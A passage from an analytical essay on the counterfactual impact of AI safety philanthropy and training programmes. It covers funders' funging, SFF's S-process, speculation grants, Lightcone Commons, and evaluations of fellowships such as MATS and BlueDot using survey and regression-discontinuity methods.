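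GiveWell also had to decide how to respond when a donor disclosed a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should receive $6.3 million in total, while the donor wanted it to have up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had recommended $1 million less from others to offset the gift, SCI's total would have stayed at $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan quiet until the other funding was settled, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million added $500,000 to SCI and freed $500,000 for other charities. In cases like this, p is the share of each dollar that other funders withdraw.

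Under an agreement to split costs, one donor's gift can also reduce what another gives later. Carl Shulman's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) considers a large donor who promises to cover a fixed percentage of a charity's funding gap each year. ("Funging" is donors' slang for giving less because somebody else gave more.) If the large donor covers half and a small donor gives an extra $100,000, the charity has $100,000 more this year. But if the unfilled part of the gap carries over, next year's gap is $100,000 smaller, and the large donor gives $50,000 less.

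### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to prevent waiting by putting everybody's preferences into a computer and working out the consequences before anyone pays. It calls this the "S-process", short for "simulation process". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), it works like this:

1. SFF invites a group of evaluators, called recommenders, to read the applications.
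2. For each applicant, each recommender draws a marginal value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has already received a given amount. The curve normally falls, because the first $100,000 matters more than the fifth.
3. Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much money they want each one to direct.
4. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn, a recommender's next slice of money goes to the applicant with the highest marginal value on that recommender's curves, counting what others have already given.
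5. The recommenders discuss their disagreements, change their curves and run the simulation again. The funders then make final adjustments.

Since each curve depends on an applicant's total funding, two recommenders won't pay for the same thing twice. But each still has a reason to wait for the other to fund a project they both want. Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Tom, each direct $200,000 in turns of $100,000, and every project needs exactly $100,000. Ruth's order of preference is A, B, D, and Tom's is A, C, E. The table compares the outcomes when Ruth is honest and when she pretends to care little about A.

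| Turn | Ruth is honest | Ruth hides her interest in A |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B |
| Tom | C | A |
| Ruth | B | D |
| Tom | E | C |

By hiding her interest, Ruth gets Tom to pay for A and replaces Tom's project E with her own project D. Oliver Habryka, who co-designed SFF's software, discussed this kind of gaming in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund. Habryka proposes that the funder move last. The funder can then direct less money through a recommender who has given a popular project a suspiciously low rank. This helps only if the funder can distinguish strategic rankings from honest disagreement.

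SFF says its process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them quite like. This protects unusual ideas but makes v′ more uncertain. If Ruth thinks project E is harmful, she has a reason not to fund A herself, because doing so leaves Tom with the money to fund E.

The turns coordinate only the money inside a round. In 2023, SFF's round overlapped with Lightspeed Grants, which had similar applicants and the same main funder, Jaan Tallinn. To avoid paying twice, SFF waited for the Lightspeed decisions and included them in its own simulation. SFF has also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list for outside donors of what its recommenders would have funded with more money.

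The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also tried to attract outside donors with matching pledges, which it pays only if an applicant raises money elsewhere. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations, including $9.7 million in matching pledges. Applicants who accepted a pledge in place of an ordinary grant got a boost in SFF's algorithm to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. The boost makes sense if the match persuades people to give more. If they would have given anyway, the applicant gets credit for money that the pledge did not attract, and has a reason to present existing donors as new ones.

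### Speculation grants

An S-process round takes six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules for 2026. To pay people sooner, SFF gives about 40 "speculators" budgets for quick grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* explains how it deducts these from later awards. If an applicant has already received Y and the next round recommends Z, the round pays only

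max(0, Z − Y)

An applicant who gets a $50,000 speculation grant and then a recommendation of $200,000 receives another $150,000. The total is the same as it would have been without the speculator, but the first $50,000 arrives months earlier. If the round recommends only $30,000, the applicant keeps the full $50,000, so the speculator has added $20,000 that the later evaluators did not think worth paying. In general, a speculation grant of Y followed by a recommendation of Z adds max(0, Y − Z).

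In the 2025 round, speculators had already paid out $6.15 million of what the recommenders later endorsed. They had also paid the same group of applicants $0.59 million beyond the recommended amounts. By this measure, about 9% of the $6.74 million total was additional money, and the rest was money the applicants would have received later anyway.

Speculators also influence which applications SFF evaluates. SFF guarantees an application a place in the round only if it has received a speculation grant, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects for newcomers, got $20,000 from speculators and a total recommendation of $200,000 in 2025. If no speculator had approved it, it might have got nothing. But if those who funded it had declined, another of the 40 speculators could easily have approved it.

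SFF refills speculators' budgets according to how highly the next round's recommenders value their grants. In its example, a speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant. The recommenders judge the grant to be worth as much as $33,000 of the round's best spending, and Tallinn chooses to pay back three times that value. The speculator's new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. This discourages careless grants, but it also rewards speculators for picking projects the recommenders will like, many of which the recommenders would probably have funded themselves. A speculator who instead backs a good project that the recommenders will undervalue adds more money but ends up with a smaller budget.

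Speed also helps only if applicants can rely on it. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 SFF stopped speculation grants to advocacy organisations after about 25 of them had expected the money. Habryka guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million.

### Lightcone Commons

In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka announced a new platform that keeps the basic mechanism but opens it to more funders. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. Funders see the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit any money, and can then follow an evaluator's recommendations or choose projects themselves.

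When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. In Habryka's example, one funder is willing to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

If the first funder is giving away $10 million and the second $5 million, the first pays two thirds of the $100,000 shared part, or about $67,000. The second pays the other third plus the remaining $50,000, or about $83,000. Without the second funder, the first would have paid $100,000, so the second funder's $83,000 adds $50,000 to the project. Without the first funder, the second would have paid the full $150,000, so the first funder's $67,000 adds nothing to the project. The first funder's only impact comes from what the second funder does with the $67,000 it saves.

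Splitting costs removes much of the benefit of waiting, because a funder who openly likes a project no longer has to pay for all of it. The platform also lets every funder respond whenever another changes a budget or ranking. The round ends only when all of them approve the result, and any funder who then fails to pay is banned.

A funder can still pay less for a popular project by hiding its interest in it or by bringing less money to the platform. For example, two funders with $10 million each would each pay half of any shared project. If one put only $5 million into the round and gave the remaining $5 million privately to its own favourites, its share would fall to a third. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which gives them an incentive to do careful work that attracts funders, but also to recommend that funders spend more.

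Funders can give individuals budgets for direct grants in urgent cases. If one of these grantors gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back to the grantor. As with speculation grants, the project gets its money sooner but doesn't get more, unless the round disagrees with the grantor. Habryka also encourages funders to repay part of a grant that the round almost funded, so that grantors lose less when they back a project the round might reject. The platform doesn't give matching pledges extra weight, so evaluators have to judge whether a match would bring in new money.

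When the platform launched, Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that other funders put in another $10 million. The tentative list of other funders included about $5 million from Moskovitz, $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund (the AI Risk Mitigation Fund), at least $5 million from two anonymous donors and $300,000 from two individuals, for a total of about $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz, the total would have been about $9.3 million, just short of the required $10 million, so his contribution might have secured Tallinn's $10 million. No other funder on the list gave enough to do this alone.

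But Tallinn might have given the $10 million through SFF instead, in which case the condition only affected which process allocated the money. At least $19 million of the $24.3 million on the list came from funders who were already supporting AI safety. The platform may well help them spend their money better, but its first round is little evidence of whether it can bring in new donors.

### What funders say about their own additionality

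Funders rarely publish reviews of what their own money added, but Open Philanthropy did so in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a competition for research on making AI safe. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the prize money, and the competition funded 37 projects.

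Open Philanthropy first looked at the about eight projects that had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute. After a year, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But Open Philanthropy was not sure that these projects depended on its money. The institute might have funded some of them anyway and given smaller grants to the rest. In that case, Open Philanthropy's contribution made grants larger overall, and the progress of these eight projects is a poor guide to its impact.

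Its influence on the selection may have mattered as much. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of these won grants. Open Philanthropy thought that the four would probably not have advanced without Amodei, and took most of the credit for their funding. But the competition had a limited budget, so those four grants probably took money from other applicants. Amodei's contribution is the difference in value between the four winners and the projects they replaced, which the review does not estimate.

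The competition's grantees also produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy wrote that the competition would have gone ahead without its funding, so its marginal effect on these wider benefits was "probably relatively small". The staff member who had managed the grant thought it was worth the money, but was less sure that it was worth the time. These people were reviewing their own work, and one of them had also helped run the competition, but they did at least consider what would have happened without the grant.

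The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, argues that it fills gaps left by other funders. Many large funders don't make grants below a few hundred thousand dollars. Some accept applications only at certain times, and others have ties to AI companies that might make them reluctant to support critics. If the fund is right about these gaps, p is low for a researcher who needs $50,000 to work independently. The fund accepts that some gaps are closing, because training programmes now do part of what its grants for career changes used to do.

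As in Carter's simulation, though, the absence of other funders could mean either that small applicants don't interest them or that the Long-Term Future Fund supports those applicants first. The fund can point out that most of the organisations once proposed as replacements never started, but they might have tried harder if the fund had closed. Stronger evidence would come from following the applicants that the fund rejected for lack of money and recording how many found funding elsewhere.

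### Do pooled government funds bring in new money?

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is harder to assess because many organisations pay for it. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, announced another £12 million and several new partners. OpenAI provided £5.6 million.

These announcements add up contributions without showing what each partner would otherwise have done with the money. A public research agency might otherwise have funded an unrelated science, in which case its contribution is new to AI safety, even if it isn't new to research. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which joined in 2026, gives to safety projects anyway, so its contribution is more likely to be money that would have gone to safety regardless. OpenAI might otherwise have spent its money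 on safety research by its own staff, grants to other outside researchers or ordinary product development, and v′ is very different for each.

How much of the £27 million is new to the field depends on who gave it and what they would have spent on safety anyway. Suppose public agencies gave £10 million and would have spent none of it on safety, while companies and philanthropies gave £17 million and would have spent half of it on safety. Then £18.5 million is new. If the agencies gave only £5 million and the others would have spent 90% of their £22 million on safety, the figure falls to £7.2 million. To narrow this range, UK AISI could publish each contribution, and the partners could publish their safety budgets from before and after they joined.

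Relabelled money can still do more good in a pool, because a pool can attract a wider range of applicants. The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and its 60 winners include economists and mathematicians. Some of them may never have applied to a charity known only within AI safety. But new money can also fund work that researchers were already doing. After the 2015 competition, Open Philanthropy became more worried about researchers who describe a project as AI safety and then carry on as before.

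### How the new money changes the calculation

New funders raise p. If each of n other funders independently has a chance q of supporting a project, the chance that at least one of them does is

p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q = 0.3, p is 0.51 with two other funders and 0.83 with five. If v and v′ stay at 10 and 6, the value of a dollar falls only from about 8.0 to 6.7. But if the extra funders have also used up the best remaining projects, so that v′ drops to 3, the value falls to 4.2, and the drop in v′ accounts for more of that decline than the rise in p.

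Nobody knows how far v′ has fallen. SFF planned to give $10–20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million, which suggests that its recommenders did not run out of projects they liked. But Habryka told Chen that a lot of the money pledged in 2026 would probably sit in bank accounts because donors would struggle to give it away. If a grant displaces one of these donors, the money it frees may sit unused for now. That makes funding a project early more valuable, because a project that waits for such a donor could wait a long time.

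The amounts could become much larger. Chen had heard a guess that donors with wealth from AI companies would give about $100 million in 2026 and a hundred times as much in 2027. Habryka found $10 billion "very plausible". These are guesses from a casual conversation, and funders' published pledges tend to be less specific about safety. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the OpenAI Foundation commits to spending at least $1 billion over the next year, but this covers life sciences, jobs and other programmes as well as "AI resilience". Only the part that goes to safety projects can raise p for another safety funder.

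The formula for p also assumes that funders decide independently. Many new donors are busy and may rely on the same few advisers, and five donors who follow one adviser act more like one funder than five. Habryka expects these advisers to hold back proposals that might seem strange to their clients. The chance of finding another backer would then rise most for established organisations with conventional plans. It might hardly change for a group that campaigns against AI companies, since many of the new donors own shares in those companies.

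## Whether training programmes add people to the field

New money does little for AI safety unless new people do useful work with it, so many funders pay for fellowships and courses that prepare people to work in the field. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 of these programmes in 2026, estimates that at least $70 million has gone into them.

*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes the funded research programmes as "structured entry points" for people outside the usual hiring routes. MATS, one of the largest, pays about 120 fellows at a time to do research with about 100 mentors. Fellows at GovAI, a policy institute, carry out a supervised project and get to know experts, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Other programmes require less commitment. AI Safety Camp's projects are part-time and online, and ML4Good's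 bootcamps each take about 20 people and cost about €30,000.

Most programmes report what their alumni did next. LASR Labs, which runs a research programme, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, counts 58 of its 83 alumni as successes. After a four-month extension to its programme in 2024, MATS reported that 75% of the scholars had published their results in some form. These figures may be accurate, but they don't measure how many people would have done the same without the programme.

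### When a placement enlarges the field

According to Thomas-Walters, a placement counts as growth only if the person would not have got the post without the programme and nobody equally good would have filled it.

Suppose a programme costs $5 million and 100 of its alumni take safety jobs. Sixty of them would have found such jobs anyway. Of the other 40, thirty took jobs for which the employer had an equally good alternative candidate. Without the programme, five of the remaining ten jobs would have stayed empty and five would have gone to somebody 80% as productive, so the field gains 5 + 5 × 0.2 = 6 researchers' worth of work. The programme therefore spent about $830,000 per researcher added, compared with $50,000 per placement.

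For N placements, the general form is

net gain = N × P(not there otherwise) × E[q − q′ | not there otherwise]

where q is how productive the alumnus is in the post and q′ is how productive the person who would have held it instead would have been, or zero if the post would have stayed empty.

This calculation treats each post separately, which can understate the gain because it ignores what the 30 candidates who lost out to alumni do next. If ten of them take safety posts that nobody else would have filled, the programme has added ten more people to the field, although none of them took part in it. If all 30 return to ordinary software jobs, it has added only the original ten.

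How much a training programme adds to the field depends largely on what the field is short of. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who found shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and estimated that research programmes alone would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. If that is right, many junior researchers are competing for the same posts, and an employer who loses one can easily find another. The field's growing budgets should create more posts, but an organisation can't hire many new staff if it has nobody to supervise them.

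### What 17 programmes publish

Thomas-Walters's audit covered research fellowships such as MATS, introductory courses such as BlueDot Impact's, and policy programmes such as Talos and the Horizon Fellowship. Thomas-Walters used AI to search for the programmes' evidence, then checked every figure against the live web page.

| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
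| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures it had fixed before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Caveats about method next to its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had only asked its participants about it. Nearly all the programmes could also compare the applicants they accepted with those they narrowly rejected, because they turn away most applicants and have their scores and contact details.

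The audit also found large differences in how programmes assess and report their results. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the least flattering estimate. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. Kairos, which runs several programmes, had just raised $50 million with the help of what it called a "shallow retrospective" on about 80 people. LASR's 90% figure appeared only in recruitment posts and Talos's figure only in an appeal for donations, and neither organisation had published an impact report. MATS and ARENA, a technical training programme, had published reports that gave lower figures and discussed their limits.

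Thomas-Walters concludes that the programmes with the most money tend to share the fewest details, but MATS weakens that pattern. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that it has more money than any of the others, and the audit ranks it among the most open. Kidd also thinks AI Safety Camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise funds, and that better-funded programmes had no need to commission one.

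An audit of public pages also can't show what funders know privately. Kidd said Coefficient had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, had written an assessment for a funding application and published it in response to the audit. ML4Good says the assessment gives a survey response rate, tries to estimate results for alumni who didn't answer, and includes a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its measures before surveying its alumni, though not before teaching them. It has no comparison group but hopes to have one for its next cohort.

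Kidd argued that Coefficient's staff might do this work better than outside evaluators, because judging a programme requires detailed knowledge of AI research. That knowledge helps staff judge the quality of a fellow's research, but it is less useful for determining whether the fellow would have done the research anyway. Nobody outside Coefficient can check how its staff answered that second question.

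### What alumni can say about their own careers

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total. Of those who replied, 78% (56 people) were working on alignment, either in a job or internship (49%) or independently (29%). The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the roughly 85 who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

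The same share, 78%, said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If these respondents split evenly between the two answers, and "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" a 75% chance, then about 41% of the publications would not have happened without MATS. MATS also reports that it sped up publication by more than six months for 10% of alumni and by one to six months for another 14%. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

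The answers can also contradict each other. One respondent, who had organised two conferences after the programme, was asked how MATS had influenced this. They ticked that it probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, that MATS had sped it up by less than six months, and that MATS had sped it up by more than six months. People find it hard to imagine how their careers would have gone without the programme, so they may give it too much credit or too little. Even alumni with perfect judgement about their own careers wouldn't know who else had applied for their jobs.

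About 30% of alumni would have attended MATS without a stipend, at a time when it was paying $4,800 a month. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps the most important result in the survey, because people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That seems plausible, but they may also have been willing to work unpaid because they thought MATS would change their careers. The figure is better evidence that the stipends made no difference to whether these people attended.

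Not all the effects were good. Without MATS, one respondent would have spent more time learning to code. Another probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure the change was for the better. People who never find a post also lose out. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that most attempts to move into the field fail, and that without better data nobody can tell whether the failure rate is healthy or wasteful.

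Selection effects make these surveys harder to interpret. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants. People who can get through such a selective process would often do well without the programme. Many applicants are also persistent. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of them, or 26%, had applied before. The problem is milder in less competitive programmes, but people still sign up because they already care about the subject. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is by a participant who had already read books and articles about AI safety, and who found the bootcamp on a job board for people who want careers with a social benefit.

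Ranking programmes by placement rate can put them in the wrong order, because some select people who were already likely to get safety jobs. Suppose a fellowship accepts people who already have a 70% chance of getting a safety job and raises it to 80%, while a course for beginners raises the chance from 5% to 25%. The fellowship's placement rate is more than three times as high, but the course adds twice as many people to the field for every hundred it accepts.

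A second MATS survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. Its analysts warn that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treat the results as an upper bound. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skills can make people more productive wherever they work, whereas a stronger CV mostly helps them get hired ahead of other candidates. Unless it also helps employers choose better, it only changes which candidates get the jobs.

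Publication records avoid the problem of who answers a survey, but they are hard to compare across cohorts. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 31 of 33 fellows in one 2024 cohort had published something, compared with 12 of 87 in a cohort that had finished about six months before the analysis. As MATS points out, the difference could reflect how long fellows have had to publish as well as whether the programme helped them.

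The largest collection of alumni records is in Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and reports that roughly 80% were working in AI safety. Clay calls the figure a rough indication, because the analysis relied partly on AI tools and had no formal definition of working in the field. The sample also includes people who were still on a fellowship and leaves out anyone who hadn't mentioned theirs on LinkedIn, which people who have left the field have less reason to do.

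Clay's data are better evidence of double counting. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so anyone who adds up the programmes' placements will count some people twice. Clay calls counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" and has asked for help measuring it.

### How many newcomers the introductory courses produce

Two analyses have tried to distinguish researchers whom training programmes added to the field from people who were already entering it. AI Safety Camp commissioned one, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, but they gave the investigation to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. The directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

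Holton looked up 101 people from three online camps and found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published on it since, not counting work from their camp project. Thirteen of the 21 had earlier research experience in AI or related subjects. The other eight, or 7.9% of the 101, had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

A survey gave a wider range. Four of 24 respondents said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The share for whom the camp was pivotal is 16.7% if the respondents are typical, or 1.6% (four out of 249) if it was pivotal for nobody who ignored the survey.

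Arb Research estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become new researchers. If a programme spends $60,000 to $300,000 per 100 participants, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. At a rate of 1.6%, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund's year-long grants for building research skills averaged $53,000.

These estimates depend on judging from a person's publication record what they would have done without the programme, and people who sign up for an AI safety camp are unusually likely to publish on AI safety. But the method at least estimates how the programme changed a person's career, which a placement rate doesn't.

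BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 of the 342 people who took the course now work roughly full time on AI safety, including 105 who did not when the course began. Staff checked the original applications of those 105 and found that only 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. They believe that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that it helped the other 85 find good roles sooner or do more in them.

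So the number of people who probably changed direction is at most a sixth of the headline figure, or about 6% of everyone who took the course. This is close to Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp, although both estimates rely on judgement and neither has a comparison group. BlueDot's use of the original applications still improves on asking alumni years later, because people wrote down their plans before the course could influence them. Some of the 85 may also have needed the course, since many people intend to change careers and never do.

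Neither estimate accounts for the people who would otherwise have filled the alumni's posts. Arb does consider who pays for the new researchers. If a university or company employs them, philanthropists get their research for free. If they depend on philanthropic grants, each one displaces a project that would otherwise have just qualified for funding, so only the difference in value between the researcher's work and that project counts as impact.

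### Speed, screening and new organisations

Kidd says that MATS mainly aims to speed up people's progress, and that it need not be the only reason they get hired. The programme chooses the strongest applicants and gives them mentors, computing power and colleagues. Kidd argues that fellows would have gone straight into a good safety job if they could, since the fellowship pays less and is less prestigious. This suggests that most fellows had no such offer when they joined, but it doesn't show how long they would have waited for one.

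Getting someone into a job sooner is valuable, but how much work it adds to the field depends on whether someone equally good would have held the post in the meantime. In the earlier example, 60 alumni would have found safety jobs anyway. If half of them start six months sooner, they do 15 extra years of work in total. If three quarters of their posts would have had an equally good occupant in the meantime, only 3.75 of those years are new to the field. By comparison, the six researchers' worth of work that the programme added would come to 18 years over three years.

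Programmes also screen candidates for employers. A small organisation hiring a researcher may not have the staff to read hundreds of applications, and MATS has already done so. Its fellows come with a reference from somebody who has watched them work for months. The reference is probably more useful than the initial screening, because MATS found that application forms explain only about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate fellows. Even a programme that produced no extra researchers could save employers a lot of time. Some of the apparent selection effect is therefore a service to employers, although that service is worth less than a placement rate suggests.

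New organisations may be the most valuable result of training programmes, because founders create new jobs. Apollo Research's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn said that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two founders and four employees of Apollo among their alumni, so adding the two programmes' claims would count Apollo twice.

Hoogland made a weaker claim about Timaeus, saying that something like its research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS probably brought it forward by more than a year.

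Other possible benefits are harder to see in a list of jobs. A programme might persuade an experienced manager to run a safety organisation's operations when they would otherwise have retrained as a junior researcher, or it might reach somebody who had never considered the field. These people are more likely to meet both of Thomas-Walters's conditions than a keen computer science graduate, but a programme that reports only its placement rate gets the same credit for placing any of them.

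### What employers could add

Comparing accepted applicants with near misses could show whether a programme changes people's careers, but not who would otherwise have done their jobs. To find that out, evaluators need to ask employers, and Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that had come close to doing this. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reported that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone "who they weren't otherwise exploring".

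An evaluator would learn most by asking employers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had never applied. If the runner-up would have been 90% as productive as the programme's alumnus, the alumnus adds the equivalent of 2.4 months of work over two years. If the employer would instead have searched for another six months before finding somebody just as good, the alumnus adds six months of work.

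Employers' answers will be biased too, because managers like to think they hired somebody exceptional. Evaluators could reduce this bias by using the rankings employers made before choosing, and by asking at the time of hiring rather than a year later. They could also find out where the runners-up went. If most of them soon took other safety jobs, the field had room for more people, and the programmes are probably adding some. If most left the field, it had more candidates than posts.

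Vacancy records would show the same thing more cheaply. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring how long each type of job stays open, how often employers readvertise it and how many people apply for each hire, and asking managers why their searches failed. If research posts attract dozens of good candidates and fill within weeks, that would suggest that another hundred junior researchers will mostly replace one another. Placing one person in an operations post that had been open for nine months would be worth far more. Kairos is building a database of consenting programme participants and job applicants, which could link these records to the programmes people attended.

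## Comparing accepted applicants with those who just missed

Applicants who score just above the acceptance cutoff are usually similar to those who score just below it. If the two groups' careers then diverge, the programme is the most likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It requires a score, a cutoff and a treatment, as Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) explain in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*. In the simplest case, everyone above the cutoff and nobody below it gets the treatment.

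Suppose a fellowship scores applicants from 40 to 100 and accepts everyone with at least 80. Eighteen months later, an evaluator looks up who works in AI safety. Among rejected applicants, the share who do rises steadily with the score, from 0% at 40 to 40% just below 80. Among accepted applicants, it rises from 52% at 80 to 72% at 100. If the scores are evenly spread, 62% of accepted applicants and 20% of rejected ones work in the field. That is a difference of 42 points, but the jump at the cutoff is only 12. If the fellowship helps everyone equally, the other 30 points are a selection effect, because people with higher scores were more likely to enter the field anyway.

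With Y for the outcome, x for the score and c for the cutoff, the jump is

effect at the cutoff = lim(x↓c) E[Y | x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | x]

The arrows mean that x approaches the cutoff from above and from below. Too few people score exactly 80 to measure the difference there directly, so the evaluator has to use people with nearby scores. Comparing everyone within five points of the cutoff gives 54.5% for accepted applicants and 37.5% for rejected ones. That difference of 17 percentage points is still too high, because the accepted applicants in that band had better scores. Fitting a line to the data on each side and comparing the two lines at 80 gives the right answer of 12 percentage points. A narrower band also reduces the error but leaves fewer people to compare.

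The method fails if anyone can push applicants over the cutoff. If reviewers raise their friends' scores from 79 to 81, for example, applicants just above the cutoff may do better because they are well connected rather than because they were accepted. This is a real danger in AI safety, a small field in which reviewers often know the applicants. One warning sign is a cluster of scores just above the cutoff and a gap just below it. Honest disagreement between reviewers doesn't cause this problem. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) explains that someone who barely passed could plausibly have failed by chance, which makes people near the cutoff comparable.

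This comparison requires that nothing else that affects outcomes changes at the cutoff score. If accepted applicants also get a desk in a well-connected research office, the jump in outcomes at the cutoff includes the effect of the desk. If the programme refers applicants who just missed to another fellowship, the evaluator is comparing two fellowships.

Some accepted applicants decline, and some rejected ones get in from a waiting list, which makes the design "fuzzy". The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in participation. If scoring above the cutoff raises the chance of taking part from 10% to 70%, and the chance of a safety job by 12 percentage points, then taking part raises the chance of a job by 12 / 0.6 = 20 points for people whose participation depended on the cutoff. At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows, so an evaluator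 would probably need each mentor's ranking instead of a single score.

### Lotteries, matching and changes over time

A lottery among qualified applicants needs fewer assumptions. If a programme has 20 places left and 40 applicants it can't confidently rank, it can draw names. The winners and losers will then be similar on average, even in qualities nobody measured, such as determination. The result also applies to all 40 applicants, not only to those at one particular score.

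Matching compares each accepted applicant with a rejected one who has a similar record, such as the same degree and number of publications. It can cover people far from the cutoff if similar people were rejected. But reviewers had some reason to accept one and not the other. If that reason was determination they noticed in an interview, and the evaluator's data don't include it, matching will attribute the effects of that determination to the programme.

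A difference-in-differences study compares how much each group changes. If accepted applicants go from two papers a year to five, and rejected ones go from one to three, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 1 paper a year. Permanent differences between the groups cancel out, but the estimate is valid only if both groups would have improved equally without acceptance. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, which follows laboratories before and after they receive grants, acknowledges that funders may be able to spot laboratories whose productivity is about to rise. Fellowships that select for promise likewise try to pick people who are about to become more productive.

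### What happened to scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Science funders have kept application scores and followed applicants' careers for decades, so they offer the best evidence on what these methods can show. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all applications for standard research grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

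That doesn't mean $1.7 million buys only one paper. Jacob and Lefgren's result fits a competitive funding market, in which scientists who lose one grant can find another. If a share r of the near misses find equivalent money, then

measured effect = (1 − r) × effect of having any grant

If 70% of rejected applicants get funding elsewhere (r = 0.7), a measured effect of 7% implies that having a grant raises output by about 23%. A funder deciding whether to make a particular grant needs the 7% figure, because it accounts for the money other funders would have provided, but the 23% figure is needed to judge whether research money is useful at all.

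Even the 7% leaves out what those other funders would have done with their money. If a charity funds an applicant who just missed, it has less to give to somebody else, who may not be in the data. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues compared research areas instead of applicants. They used quirks in NIH's rules that gave some areas more money than others, and found that extra funding led to more patents from drug and biotechnology companies. This method captures more of the effect of adding money to a field than comparing applicants, which shows what happens when one person gets a grant and another doesn't.

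*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a Dutch scheme that had given €2.4 billion to 3,660 researchers. The paper compares applicants for the scheme's €250,000 early-career grants who ranked one or two places above the funding line with those who ranked one or two places below it.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
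| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later grants, not counting the original grant. The early grant helped them win further grants, partly because those who just missed stopped applying. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff.

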